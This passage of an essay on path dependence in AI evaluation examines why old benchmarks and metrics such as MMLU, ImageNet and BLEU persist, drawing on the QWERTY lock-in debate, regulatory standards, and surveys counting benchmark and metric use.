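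A further experiment suggests that much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU was skill with the multiple-choice format. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when the program checked which answer a model rated as the most likely continuation. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models had a large advantage.

Uneven preparation can also make tests disagree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs, ignoring ties. After the models received equal training, the average rose to 0.76, or about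 88% of pairs. Even the two mathematics tests had a tau of only 0.55 before this training, compared with 0.84 after it.

Wang and Heckel (2026), a separate group in Munich, reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They gave each model one solved example and then let it practise on the test questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Before this practice, versions of a model that developers had specially trained for mathematical reasoning led the original by an average of 27 points, but afterwards the lead almost disappeared. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill family kept an advantage, so some of the reported gains were probably real improvements in reasoning.

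Equal training shows which model has the most potential, which is useful to anyone planning to train it further. A customer using a model without further training still needs the ordinary ranking, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to train their models. Zhang and colleagues also tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

These findings weaken the case for keeping old tests of language models. Developers have probably prepared most for the best-known test, and some will have prepared more than others. Its ranking of models can therefore become inaccurate while scores are still far from the maximum, and users would see no sign on the leaderboard that they should switch tests.

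### Hard tests of the wrong thing

Researchers replace saturated tests because they have become too easy, but a test can also be hard because it is flawed. If a third of a benchmark's official answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 67%, and there would still appear to be plenty of room for progress. Researchers might even prefer such a test because, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note, the case for a new method depends largely on beating the previous record, and a low record looks easier to beat.

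Of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet's competition, 118 are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Rising scores gave researchers a reason to look for a harder test, but not for one with a more balanced mix of classes.

Defenders can reply that people leave tests for other reasons too, as OpenAI did when it found faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to the harder SWE-Bench Pro, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But someone had to pay engineers to examine the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and whoever pays may have an interest in the result. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, which gives the company a motive to retire it.

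Hardt's work suggests another reply, that a test of the wrong thing may still rank models correctly. This is plausible when abilities rise together. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after equal training. However, their benchmarks covered language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. None measured whether a model behaves safely, so the result does not answer Lotfi and colleagues' doubts about safety benchmarks.

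### When users cannot leave

Donoho's account assumes that researchers can use data and code without anyone's permission. Users of a legally required test lack that freedom.

Saturation is also a weaker sign in certification that a test needs replacing. Researchers conclude that they need a new benchmark when every model scores 99%, but a regulator may reasonably conclude that a safety test is working when every product passes, because the test is meant to keep bad products off the market, not to rank the good ones.

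The defence based on rankings also fails for certificates, which usually depend on reaching a fixed standard. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet test and 67.0% on the new one. With a pass mark of 75%, it would have passed the first test and failed the second, although it ranked the same on both.

A defender could answer that the argument was only about research. Regulators could also plan for replacement from the start. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark, and a regulator could write a similar condition into a rule, though someone would still have to decide when it had been met.

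## The case for stable, narrow criteria

Some old tests last because their users are right to keep them. The fullest argument for this view is about technology in general and comes from the economists who disputed David's QWERTY story. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to the Dvorak layout.

### The typing trials

People who think that QWERTY beat a better keyboard have relied heavily on a US Navy trial from 1944. The Library of Congress (2023) puts the reported gain from switching to Dvorak at about 74%. In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis describe searching several major libraries for the Navy's report before finding a copy at Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

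In its trial of the Dvorak keyboard, the Navy scored two groups of typists differently. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours. Eighteen others, who started at 29 words a minute, had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. The Navy compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, but used the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which hid some of that group's improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the keyboard, was then the Navy's top expert on such studies, and a later researcher reported that Dvorak had run the trial.

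In 1956 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, announced its own trial of Dvorak and within months decided to stay with QWERTY. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later ran laboratory experiments to see how often people stick with an inferior product. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, reports that they found no examples. This is weak evidence about skills that take years to build, because a laboratory session is much shorter than a typist's career.

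Anyone who claims that a better AI test lost to an established one faces a similar problem, because the people who design a test usually publish the first evidence of its quality and, like Dvorak, have a stake in the result.

### Harmless, unlucky and avoidable

Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) distinguishes three situations that other economists had tended to treat as one. Suppose that in 2015 a group of hospitals agreed to judge all fracture-finding software on the same 2,000 X-rays, and that they still use them.

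In first-degree path dependence, the early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Perhaps the hospitals could have compared the programs equally well with a different 2,000 X-rays. If so, replacing the set now would cost money without improving the comparison.

In second-degree path dependence, people regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. The hospitals may now want to test models that write whole radiology reports, and wish they had kept the radiologists' notes along with the images. If nobody in 2015 could have foreseen this need, Liebowitz and Margolis would not call the choice inefficient.

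Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error in which people pass up a better option that is known and achievable, either at the time of the original choice or now. The hospitals would have made this error in 2015 if they had known that every X-ray came from one make of scanner and could have added X-rays from other makes cheaply. They would be making it today if they would all gain from a new set, even after paying to switch, but each was waiting for the others to move. If a new set is worth $10 million to the hospitals, they are right to stay with the old one when switching costs $12 million, but they waste $4 million by staying when it costs $6 million.

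Only avoidable errors show that people chose badly when left to choose for themselves. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers on path dependence use the many harmless and unlucky cases to make avoidable errors seem common. The same complaint applies to any argument that AI evaluation has gone wrong because an old benchmark is still popular.

They expect avoidable errors to be rare because anyone who knows of a better option can profit from it. In the earlier example based on Arthur's model, the first newcomer would need a reward worth more than 7 to choose the new test C over the established test A. Each user who joins makes C worth 0.5 more to the next, so no reward would be needed after 14 users, and the total cost would be about 53. If later users had the same tastes, the owner of C could charge a small fee from the 16th user onward and would roughly break even by the 29th.

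The history of video recorders fits this account. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. The rival VHS format could record for longer, and its backers recruited partners such as RCA, which began selling VHS machines in 1977. Within months, VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

However, Sony's rivals owned their format and could expect to earn back what they spent promoting it. Many AI benchmarks are free for anyone to use, so their creators cannot pay early users and recover the money from later ones. A company that sells certificates could do so more easily, but only if the regulator accepts its test.

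### David's reply

David thought that this scheme defined the problem out of existence. If everyone would be better off after paying every cost of moving, including the cost of reaching an agreement, rational people would already have moved. Such cases will therefore be "as scarce as hens' teeth" (David, 2000, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*). David uses "lock-in" for any state, good or bad, that people cannot leave without an outside push.

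David also objects to treating the cost of switching as a given. The hospitals may be right not to spend $12 million on a $10 million improvement, but they might have avoided that cost by choosing more carefully in 2015. This objection is partly unfair to Liebowitz and Margolis, who count a choice as an avoidable error even if the better option is no longer available, provided somebody knew, or could have found out, that it was better. David replies that people can often learn more before they commit themselves, so governments should try to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers would like. Liebowitz and Margolis are wary of claims about what different research spending would have revealed, since nobody can check them.

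The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, considers it circular to argue that the market would have corrected any serious error, so none can have lasted. David also asks why critics of the market should have to show that the losses are large when its defenders do not have to show that the losses are small. For AI tests, it seems reasonable to expect evidence from anyone who wants a change that is hard to undo, whether that is abolishing an established certificate or writing a new benchmark into law.

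### What stability is good for

A test that stays the same lets people compare results over time. Scores can fall sharply when the same models are run on a new test, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test. A regulator who switched tests between two annual reports could easily mistake the drop for a decline in quality.

Stable criteria help manufacturers to plan. A firm that spends three years developing a product needs to know at the start what the product must achieve, and a small firm is less able than a large one to pay for a second round of tests if the rules change. Stable criteria also make results easier to contest. If the data and the scoring rule are fixed, a rival, a customer or a court can ask someone else to repeat the test.

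These benefits come from keeping a test fixed, so a new test could provide them equally well if people left it unchanged for long enough. They are reasons to change tests rarely, but they don't favor the first test over later ones.

### Testing for a declared use

The argument for narrow criteria is separate from the argument for stable ones. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why a system with one task is easier to test. Its developers trained it for a particular task, so evaluators know what to measure. They also know what sort of input it will receive, so they can test it across the range of its use. Typically they hold back some data with known answers during training, then count how many the system gets right, and another team can repeat the count.

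A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so evaluators try to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues consider the link between scores on these tests and real work "quite tenuous". Benchmark questions often look little like the jobs people give models, and a model can behave very differently after further training or with a different prompt. The risks also depend on the job. A bank that uses a model to assess mortgage applications has to worry about discrimination, a law firm about invented facts, and a publisher of children's stories about unsuitable material. There is no agreed list of jobs that a model would have to do well to count as generally able, let alone generally safe.

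Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators usually base rules on uses and consequences rather than on technical features such as a model's size. One of their examples is the European Union's law on genetically modified crops, which covers plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which the law treated differently, although the resulting crops may be just as risky. A criterion can evidently be too narrow if it specifies a technique when people are worried about a result.

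They would allow technical criteria when rules about use are impractical, the danger is severe and plausibly due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They have in mind dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Waiting to see how customers use such a model could be disastrous. This is a large exception, because much of the testing of the most capable models is about such dangers.

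Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, apply similar reasoning to the police. A face-matching program has an error rate, which researchers can break down by ethnicity, sex or age, and what one police force learns about the program is useful to another. A summary of a witness statement is much harder to score. Every sentence in the summary may be true, and it may still mislead an officer by leaving something out. To check it properly, the officer has to read the statement, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

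Relins and Birks conclude that a police force should prefer a narrow tool wherever one can do the job and the force has the data and expertise to build it. Where this is impossible, the force should record why. They call this "technological parsimony". They acknowledge that narrow tools also fail, citing research on facial recognition and on programs that predict reoffending, but point out that researchers were able to find and measure those failures.

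Relins and Birks also reject the easy workaround of packaging a general-purpose model as a tool for one declared use. They argue that the classification must "follow the model, not the wrapper". This seems too strict for some uses. If a force uses a general-purpose model only to sort incident reports into ten fixed categories, testers can count its mistakes as they would for a narrow tool, though they would have to repeat the count whenever the supplier changed the model. But Relins and Birks are right about free text, because declaring that a model is for summarising witness statements does not settle what a correct summary is. Testing by declared use therefore works best when people can mark the model's answers as right or wrong.

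### Leaving the frontier to others

Standards bodies also have to choose which parts of AI to standardise. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using bias in large language models as their case study. They propose that traditional bodies such as ISO should keep to well-established, "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to newer, faster organisations.

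The slow pace of standard-setting is one reason to keep criteria stable and narrow. ISO takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard, and developers may update a language model many times in that period. ISO also works by consensus, which is hard to reach on subjects that researchers do not yet understand. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

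The proposal depends on a distinction between standards, which set general rules and processes, and specifications, which give detailed technical requirements. A standard might require companies to test a model for bias before release and after every major update. A specification would name the tests and explain how to run them. Roberts and Ziosi would assign the job of writing specifications to groups such as MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, and to governments' AI safety institutes.

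Roberts and Ziosi considered letting the newer groups take over completely, as happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force's standards won out over ISO's. But internet companies needed common standards for their networks to connect. AI companies can sell their models without any agreement about bias, so they need outside pressure, and governments already use the traditional bodies to apply it. Roberts and Ziosi also doubt that ISO could just work faster. Its fast-track procedures are still slow compared with the pace of AI, and they involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to get the standards they want.

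### When settled criteria become the default

If standards bodies write down only what experts have settled, the official criteria will usually describe an earlier kind of system. A regulator or buyer who needs a criterion for a new system will find the old one already published as an official standard, so a cautious policy meant to avoid lock-in could cause it.

There are signs of this already. Roberts and Ziosi report that many existing standards on bias had task-specific classifiers in mind, which are programs that sort cases into categories. America's "four-fifths rule" works well for programs like these. It treats a gap as possible discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. If a program shortlists 50% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, the ratio is 70%, so the rule flags it. A language model that writes job references doesn't select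 anybody. It could regularly call men "brilliant" and women "helpful", and the rule would not detect this. (Even for classifiers the rule is not settled everywhere, since one interviewee said that it would be illegal to use a standard based on it in the UK.)

Lawmakers have made similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill that covers AI systems that generate content but requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind their outputs. A lender could list those factors for a credit-scoring program, but nobody could for a chatbot. Relins and Birks find that police guidance still relies on expert evaluation and human review, safeguards that they think "survive in form but have lost their substance" when applied to general-purpose models.

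These examples support the claim that older criteria shape how people judge newer systems. They are weaker evidence of an avoidable error, because Relins and Birks themselves believe that nobody yet has an adequate way to test general-purpose models for police work. But an official can still avoid using a test known not to fit by admitting that no suitable test exists.

Relins and Birks recommend that officials state in every guidance document which provisions apply to narrow systems and which to general-purpose models. This would take little effort and would make it harder to apply an old criterion by accident. They also want police forces to stop using general-purpose models in operations until researchers have developed tests for the specific tasks involved. The lack of a test would then be a reason not to use the model, so nobody would need to substitute an old test.

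During a pause, officers would lose time that the software might have saved them. Relins and Birks reply that once a force depends on a system, the money already spent and the habits of its staff will make the system hard to withdraw. David similarly advises delaying commitments that are hard to reverse. He adds that delay is worthwhile only while people are learning something useful from it, so the case for a pause depends on somebody funding the research.

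Wang and colleagues reply instead that a rule against discrimination in hiring does not go out of date when the software changes, because it applies to an employer whatever software the employer uses. Evaluators would still have to work out how to detect discrimination by a new kind of system, but the law would not tie them to the old method. Wang and colleagues also want lawmakers to plan from the start to regularly revise any rule that depends on technical details.

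Roberts and Ziosi propose keeping standards general enough to outlast particular tests. If a standard requires a company to test for bias, and a separate specification names the test, the test can change without another three years of negotiation. But a company could follow every step of such a standard and still use a poor test. The quality of the test would depend largely on the organisations that write the specifications, and Roberts and Ziosi note that these tend to work more closely with the leading AI companies than traditional standards bodies do.

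## Do early AI benchmarks persist?

Several teams have counted which benchmarks people use. Their counts, most of which cover published research, help to show whether people keep using old benchmarks after better ones appear.

### Concentration from 2015 to 2020

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied whether machine-learning researchers were spreading their work over many datasets or concentrating on a few. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, using data from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued papers, datasets and results.

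They measured crowding with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if the papers on a task use all of its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. With a correction for small samples, the formula is:

G = average gap in use between two datasets / (2 × average use per dataset)

Suppose a task has four datasets, which papers have used 40 times in total. If each dataset has 10 uses, there are no gaps and G is 0. If one has 28 uses and the others have 4 each, three of the six pairs differ by 24 and the other three don't differ. The average gap is then 12, and dividing it by twice the average use, which is 20, gives a G of 0.60.

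The median task in 2020 also had a Gini coefficient of 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the example, a rise of that size would increase the favourite dataset's share of uses from about 62% to 70%.

This is evidence of growing concentration, but it is little evidence about persistence, because a task could have a Gini of 0.60 every year even if the most used dataset changed each time.

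Koch and colleagues also found that in half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved a dataset created for another task. The equivalent figure was 71.9% in computer vision but only 27.4% in language research. In half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the different datasets in use were made for that task, but researchers used them less often than those created for other tasks. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers used a dataset designed for generating images.

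Researchers can reuse a dataset without its original test criterion, so reuse does not by itself show that early criteria influence later work. ImageNet was built for recognising objects and is now a common test for image generators, but they are not graded on whether they can name the object in a photograph. Koch and colleagues counted datasets, so their figures do not measure how often the original criterion was reused with the data.

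Datasets from twelve institutions, mostly Western universities and companies, accounted for over half of all use. This might reflect the institutions' prestige, but large datasets are also expensive to build, and some need private material such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars.

Concentration grew more slowly in language research than elsewhere, and in some versions of the statistical model it did not grow at all. Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to collect and label than other data, or that the larger language communities are better able to produce their own datasets, but they leave the question open.

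### Thousands of benchmarks, many hardly used

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used the same website to follow 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. Only 51% had results from three or more points in time, so roughly half were used too little to lock researchers into using them.

For 654 benchmarks with a longer record, the team sorted the curves of best scores by shape. There were 1,079 curves, because some benchmarks use several measures:

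| Shape of the curve | Number of curves |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 460 |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 |
| Little change, then a sudden jump | 241 |

About a third of the curves levelled off early. This can happen because scores are near the maximum, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest, and the curve alone does not show which cause applies. The sudden jumps are a reason not to give up on a benchmark the first time progress stalls.

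Ott and colleagues found that researchers abandoned very few benchmarks before 2020. More benchmarks had no further results after 2020, and the number was highest for 2021. However, the data ended in mid-2022, so some of those benchmarks may still have been in use.

Some datasets were used far more than others. Among language datasets with their first results in 2018, as many papers used the top 22% as used all the rest combined, and the figure for vision was almost the same. A head start of several years cannot explain this gap, because these datasets all started in the same year. Use was even more concentrated when the team included datasets from every year, with the top 10% in language and the top 5% in vision matching all the others combined.

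Path dependence could produce this extra concentration, since the older datasets had longer to build up a following. But the concentration could also appear if each year's researchers ignored what earlier ones had done, because researchers have had more years to use a dataset from 2012 than one from 2018. To find out whether an early start still attracts users, one would have to look only at new users.

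### BLEU and its 108 rivals

A scoring rule can outlast the datasets used with it. WMT, the main annual conference and contest in machine translation, regularly releases new texts to translate, but researchers have scored the results with the same rule, BLEU, since the early 2000s.

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, checked 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. Of these papers, 98.8% reported BLEU scores, and the share barely changed over the decade. BLEU was the only measure in 74.3% of the papers, which used no other automatic score and no human judges. In 2019 and 2020, this figure rose to 82.1%.

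Researchers proposed at least 108 new automatic scores during the decade and presented them as closer to human judgement than BLEU. Of these, 89% never appeared in a translation paper at the field's main conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them. Only two, RIBES and chrF, appeared in more than two papers.

Marie and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers keep using BLEU. Researchers want to compare their results with earlier ones, and they have a sense of how large a given difference in BLEU is. Reviewers also ask for it. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported another metric, METEOR, without BLEU. These pressures make it harder to switch metrics, which can produce lock-in.

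However, some of the scores that researchers were trying to keep comparable were not comparable to begin with. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from earlier papers instead of running the older systems again. A BLEU score depends on how the researcher prepares the text, for example by removing capital letters or separating punctuation from words. Marie and colleagues scored one system's translations from Japanese and got results from 25.5 to 27.8, on a scale of 0 to 100, by changing only the preparation.

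A difference of that size can decide which system looks best. In a 2020 contest, another system beat this one by 1.1 BLEU points, a margin that most papers would have presented as clear evidence of better translation. Human judges preferred the system with the lower BLEU score, and chrF also scored it higher.

### How good the alternatives are

If most of the 108 rivals were only slightly better, researchers might have been right to ignore them. The case for switching became stronger in 2020 with COMET, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

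In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) counted the scores used in 345 translation papers from 2020 to 2023. They also compared several scores with human judgements from WMT's 2023 contest. For some languages, experts had marked the errors in each translation, and for others, people had rated translations from 0 to 100. A correlation of 1 means a score rises and falls exactly in line with the human judgements, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

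| Score | Correlation with experts' error marks | Correlation with ratings | Papers using it, out of 345 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.92 | 0.93 | 36 |
| BLEURT | 0.87 | 0.92 | 10 |
| BERTScore | 0.86 | 0.82 | 15 |
| BLEU | 0.43 | −0.01 | 341 |
| chrF | 0.39 | 0.29 | 30 |

The top three scores use neural networks to compare meaning, while BLEU and chrF count matching text. BLEU was by far the most popular, but its result was much worse than those of the neural scores and well below the 0.70 that Reiter found in most comparisons of older translation systems. All the human judgements came from one year's contest, so the exact figures could easily differ in another year.

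Much of BLEU's weakness came from how researchers apply it. They usually add up the matches across the whole test, so long sentences count for more. When Cavalin and colleagues scored each sentence separately and averaged the scores, BLEU's correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.73. This method requires no new data and the standard software already supports it, but only one of the 345 papers had used it.

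That looks like an avoidable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, but most of the researchers could hardly have known what they were losing, since Cavalin and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had shown why one method was preferable. The evidence would be stronger if papers were still adding up matches in the old way several years after the comparison appeared.

Researchers also have good reasons to keep using BLEU. Neural scores work well for about a hundred languages, while almost 7,000 others have too little data even to train a translation system. BLEU needs only a human translation to compare against. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) adds that BLEU's near-universal use has left a valuable record of the field's progress. Neither reason justifies using BLEU alone for a language such as German, where researchers could also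 report COMET.

### What translation researchers use now

BLEU is still the most common automatic score in translation papers, according to a survey by Yang and colleagues that covers 2020 to 2025. It appears in 81.5% of all papers that deal with translation and in 87.4% of those that deal only with translation. COMET has been the second most common since 2022.

These figures are lower than the 98.8% in the two earlier counts, which may mean that BLEU has begun to decline. But some of the difference may come from the method, because Yang and colleagues used language models to find and read the papers, while the earlier teams searched for words in titles and checked the papers by hand. Yang and colleagues call the general pattern "metric inertia" and find that researchers usually report the older scores alongside newer ones, which lets them gain most of the benefit of COMET without giving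 up BLEU.

Human judgement remains less common than either score. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) found that 55 of 82 papers from the main 2025 conferences on building translation systems reported no human evaluation. That is an improvement on the papers that Marie and colleagues collected, over 90% of which had none. Zouhar and Kocmi attribute the lack of human evaluation partly to awkward software, and wrote a simpler program for collecting people's ratings.

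In WMT's own 2025 contest, by contrast, the organisers published an early ranking based on automatic scores, but told entrants in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that an official ranking by human judges would replace it. For the next contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system, instead of first using automatic scores to eliminate weak ones. WMT also runs a contest for automatic scoring methods, ranking them by how closely their scores match human verdicts.

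BLEU persists much more strongly in individual papers than in the official results of the field's main contest, probably partly because human evaluation takes so much work. The 2025 contest used 158 human judges over two months, which is reasonable for a ranking that the whole field will consult but far too much for one research team testing a small change.

### Company announcements in 2025

The companies that build the best-known models seem much quicker to adopt new tests. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 71.9% were no more than about three years old.

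Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer each, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one announcement. AIME 2025, a set of problems from that year's edition of an American school mathematics contest, was the most common and appeared in 46.8% of announcements. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

These results count against the idea that old benchmarks keep newer ones out. They do not show that concentration has disappeared, because Ott and colleagues also found a few popular tests and many rarely used ones. They also do not show a trend, because Baack and colleagues studied only one year, and company announcements are a different kind of source from research papers. A company that wants its model to look impressive can leave out any test on which the model does badly.

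Counting benchmarks by name also makes the turnover look larger than it is. MMLU, which dates from 2020, still came tenth in Baack and colleagues' popularity ranking, which combined the number of developers and the number of announcements. Its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, came fourth, and MMMLU, a translation of its questions into other languages, tied for eleventh. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 were both in the top five. The questions change from one year's AIME to the next, but a model still succeeds by giving the right final answer to a school contest problem.

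Baack and colleagues also argue that criticism does little to reduce a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Over 60% of the benchmark's mentions that year came after this report. But Humanity's Last Exam was new in 2025 and still spreading, so its mentions would probably have risen anyway, and they might have risen faster without the criticism. If developers do keep using a flawed test that is only a few months old, the reason cannot be a long history of past results.

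### Do older benchmarks work less well?

A benchmark's age matters partly because many old benchmarks no longer work well. In a sample of 60 language-model benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found that 54.5% of those more than five years old were highly saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old.

The difference between older and newer benchmarks was smaller than one might expect and not statistically significant. A developer who replaced a five-year-old benchmark with a randomly chosen new one would often get another that could not separate the leading models. Expert-written tests held up somewhat better than others of similar age, so it may be more useful to ask how a benchmark was made than when.

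Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but the link was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for the benchmarks' age. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to reduce saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, too few to be sure.

The sample probably makes old benchmarks look better than they are. Akhtar and colleagues found candidates largely through developers' reports from 2022 to 2025, and a benchmark found this way had to appear in at least five of them. An old benchmark that saturated in 2019 and then disappeared would not qualify, so the old ones in the study are mostly those that lasted unusually well. The study also measures saturation at only one moment, so it cannot show whether developers kept using a test after it stopped distinguishing between models or had mostly used it before then.

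### Why popularity does not reveal its cause

In the example with four datasets, one had 28 of the 40 uses. It may have been the best dataset, or the four may have been equally good but only this one was free and easy to download. Or it may have come out a year before the others, and people then used it because others did. The Gini coefficient is 0.60 whichever explanation is correct.

None of the counts above can establish why a few datasets become very popular, because three different explanations predict the same result. Koch and colleagues accept that a field needs to concentrate on a benchmark to some extent to find out whether it works, and that only a few institutions can afford to build the largest datasets. They also suspect a "Matthew effect", in which successful benchmarks and the institutions behind them gain more prestige than they deserve.

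Like popularity, long survival does not prove that a benchmark is locked in. If BLEU had been the best affordable score in every year since 2002, researchers would have kept using it without any lock-in. Path dependence is also possible when benchmarks are replaced quickly, because an early test can influence the design of its successors, as MMLU did.

Popularity can also make a test better and easier to use. Programmers wrote SacreBLEU, a free program that standardises the preparation of text, because so many people were already using BLEU. A researcher who compared scores today and found BLEU the most convenient might conclude that convenience explains its success, when the convenience is partly a result of that success. A statistical model that adjusts for present-day convenience could therefore remove some of the effect it was meant to detect.

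### How to test for an early start

A better study would compare pairs of rival tests that were about equally good but came out at different times. Translation scores would be a convenient start, because researchers can measure each score's quality by its correlation with human judgement. They would also need to match the tests on cost and languages covered at the time the later test appeared.

The study should then count how many researchers new to the task chose the earlier test. Newcomers have no past results to protect, but they still benefit from using what others use. If only quality and cost affect the choice, the earlier test should lead in about half of the pairs. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, the earlier test would lead in at least 35 of 50 pairs in only about one in 300 studies.

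Arthur's model predicts more specifically that the advantage comes from having more users, not from age. A test two years older than its rival but with no users should do no better, while one that had gained a hundred users in six months should do much better. If age mattered and the number of users did not, some other explanation would be more likely.

The main weakness of such a study is that release dates are not random. People often design a new test to fix the faults of an old one, so later tests may be better in ways that are hard to measure, which would hide the benefit of an early start. The most useful pairs would be those where one test was late for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as a slow legal review of the data. The study would also have to include tests that failed, such as most of BLEU's 108 rivals, which are easy to overlook because nobody used them.

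BLEU and chrF are close to such a pair. Maja Popović proposed chrF in 2015, thirteen years after BLEU. It compares runs of characters instead of words, but it uses the same human translations, and SacreBLEU calculates both. In the comparison by Cavalin and colleagues, chrF did about as well as BLEU on one kind of human judgement and better on the other. But 341 papers used BLEU and only 30 used chrF.

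Neither quality nor cost can easily explain a gap that large, so this is fairly good evidence that BLEU's early start still helps it. But BLEU and chrF are only one pair, and an unusual one, because BLEU may be the most firmly established score in the field. COMET came out five years after chrF but appeared in slightly more of the papers, so a newer score can gain users if it is clearly better.

An experiment could test more directly whether worry about reviewers keeps authors using BLEU. Before its submission deadline, a conference could tell a randomly chosen half of its likely authors that reviewers would accept any well-tested score in place of BLEU. If those authors then used BLEU much less than the others, worry about reviewers must have been a reason some of them used it. If they used it just as often, more likely explanations would be the desire to compare results with earlier papers,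 habit, and a real preference for BLEU.

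## From single-task tests to tests of general-purpose models

A new test often works in much the same way as the one it replaces, and counting named benchmarks can miss this kind of persistence. In the late 1980s, DARPA and the US standards agency, now called NIST, settled on a format for testing speech recognition in which everyone used the same data, nobody saw the answers in advance, and a program calculated the score. Many of the tests that companies cited in 2026 still use much of this format, although the models can now do thousands of different jobs.

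### The common task method

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes three parts of the common task method: a public set of training examples with correct answers, competitors who each try to build a program that predicts such answers, and a referee who scores the programs.

The common task method was partly a response to criticism from the engineer John Pierce, who had complained that researchers were letting glamorous theories distract them from how well their systems worked. The method let funders see steady progress even when nobody had made a breakthrough. Researchers who had been getting new results about twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

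NIST later applied a similar approach to face recognition, spending over $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on a programme called FERET. Before FERET, few developers had tested their programs on the same photographs, so nobody could properly compare the results.

These tests were narrow on purpose. The sponsors wanted machines that could transcribe speech or recognise faces, so the tests had machines do those tasks.

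### What later tests kept

The best-known tests of the next three decades kept fixed questions and automatic scoring, but changed other parts of the format:

| Test | Training data supplied | Test answers kept secret | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, late 1980s | Yes | Yes | Error rate on one task |
| ImageNet competition, from 2010 | Yes | Yes | Error rate on one task |
| GLUE (2018) and SuperGLUE (2019) | Yes, for each task | Yes | Average over eight or nine tasks |
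| MMLU (2020) | Only a few examples | No | Average over 57 subjects |

With ImageNet, the test was no longer tied to a particular job. Hardly anyone needed software that could sort photographs into 1,000 assorted classes. But the full collection had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the popular datasets before it, so it looked like a test of general object recognition.

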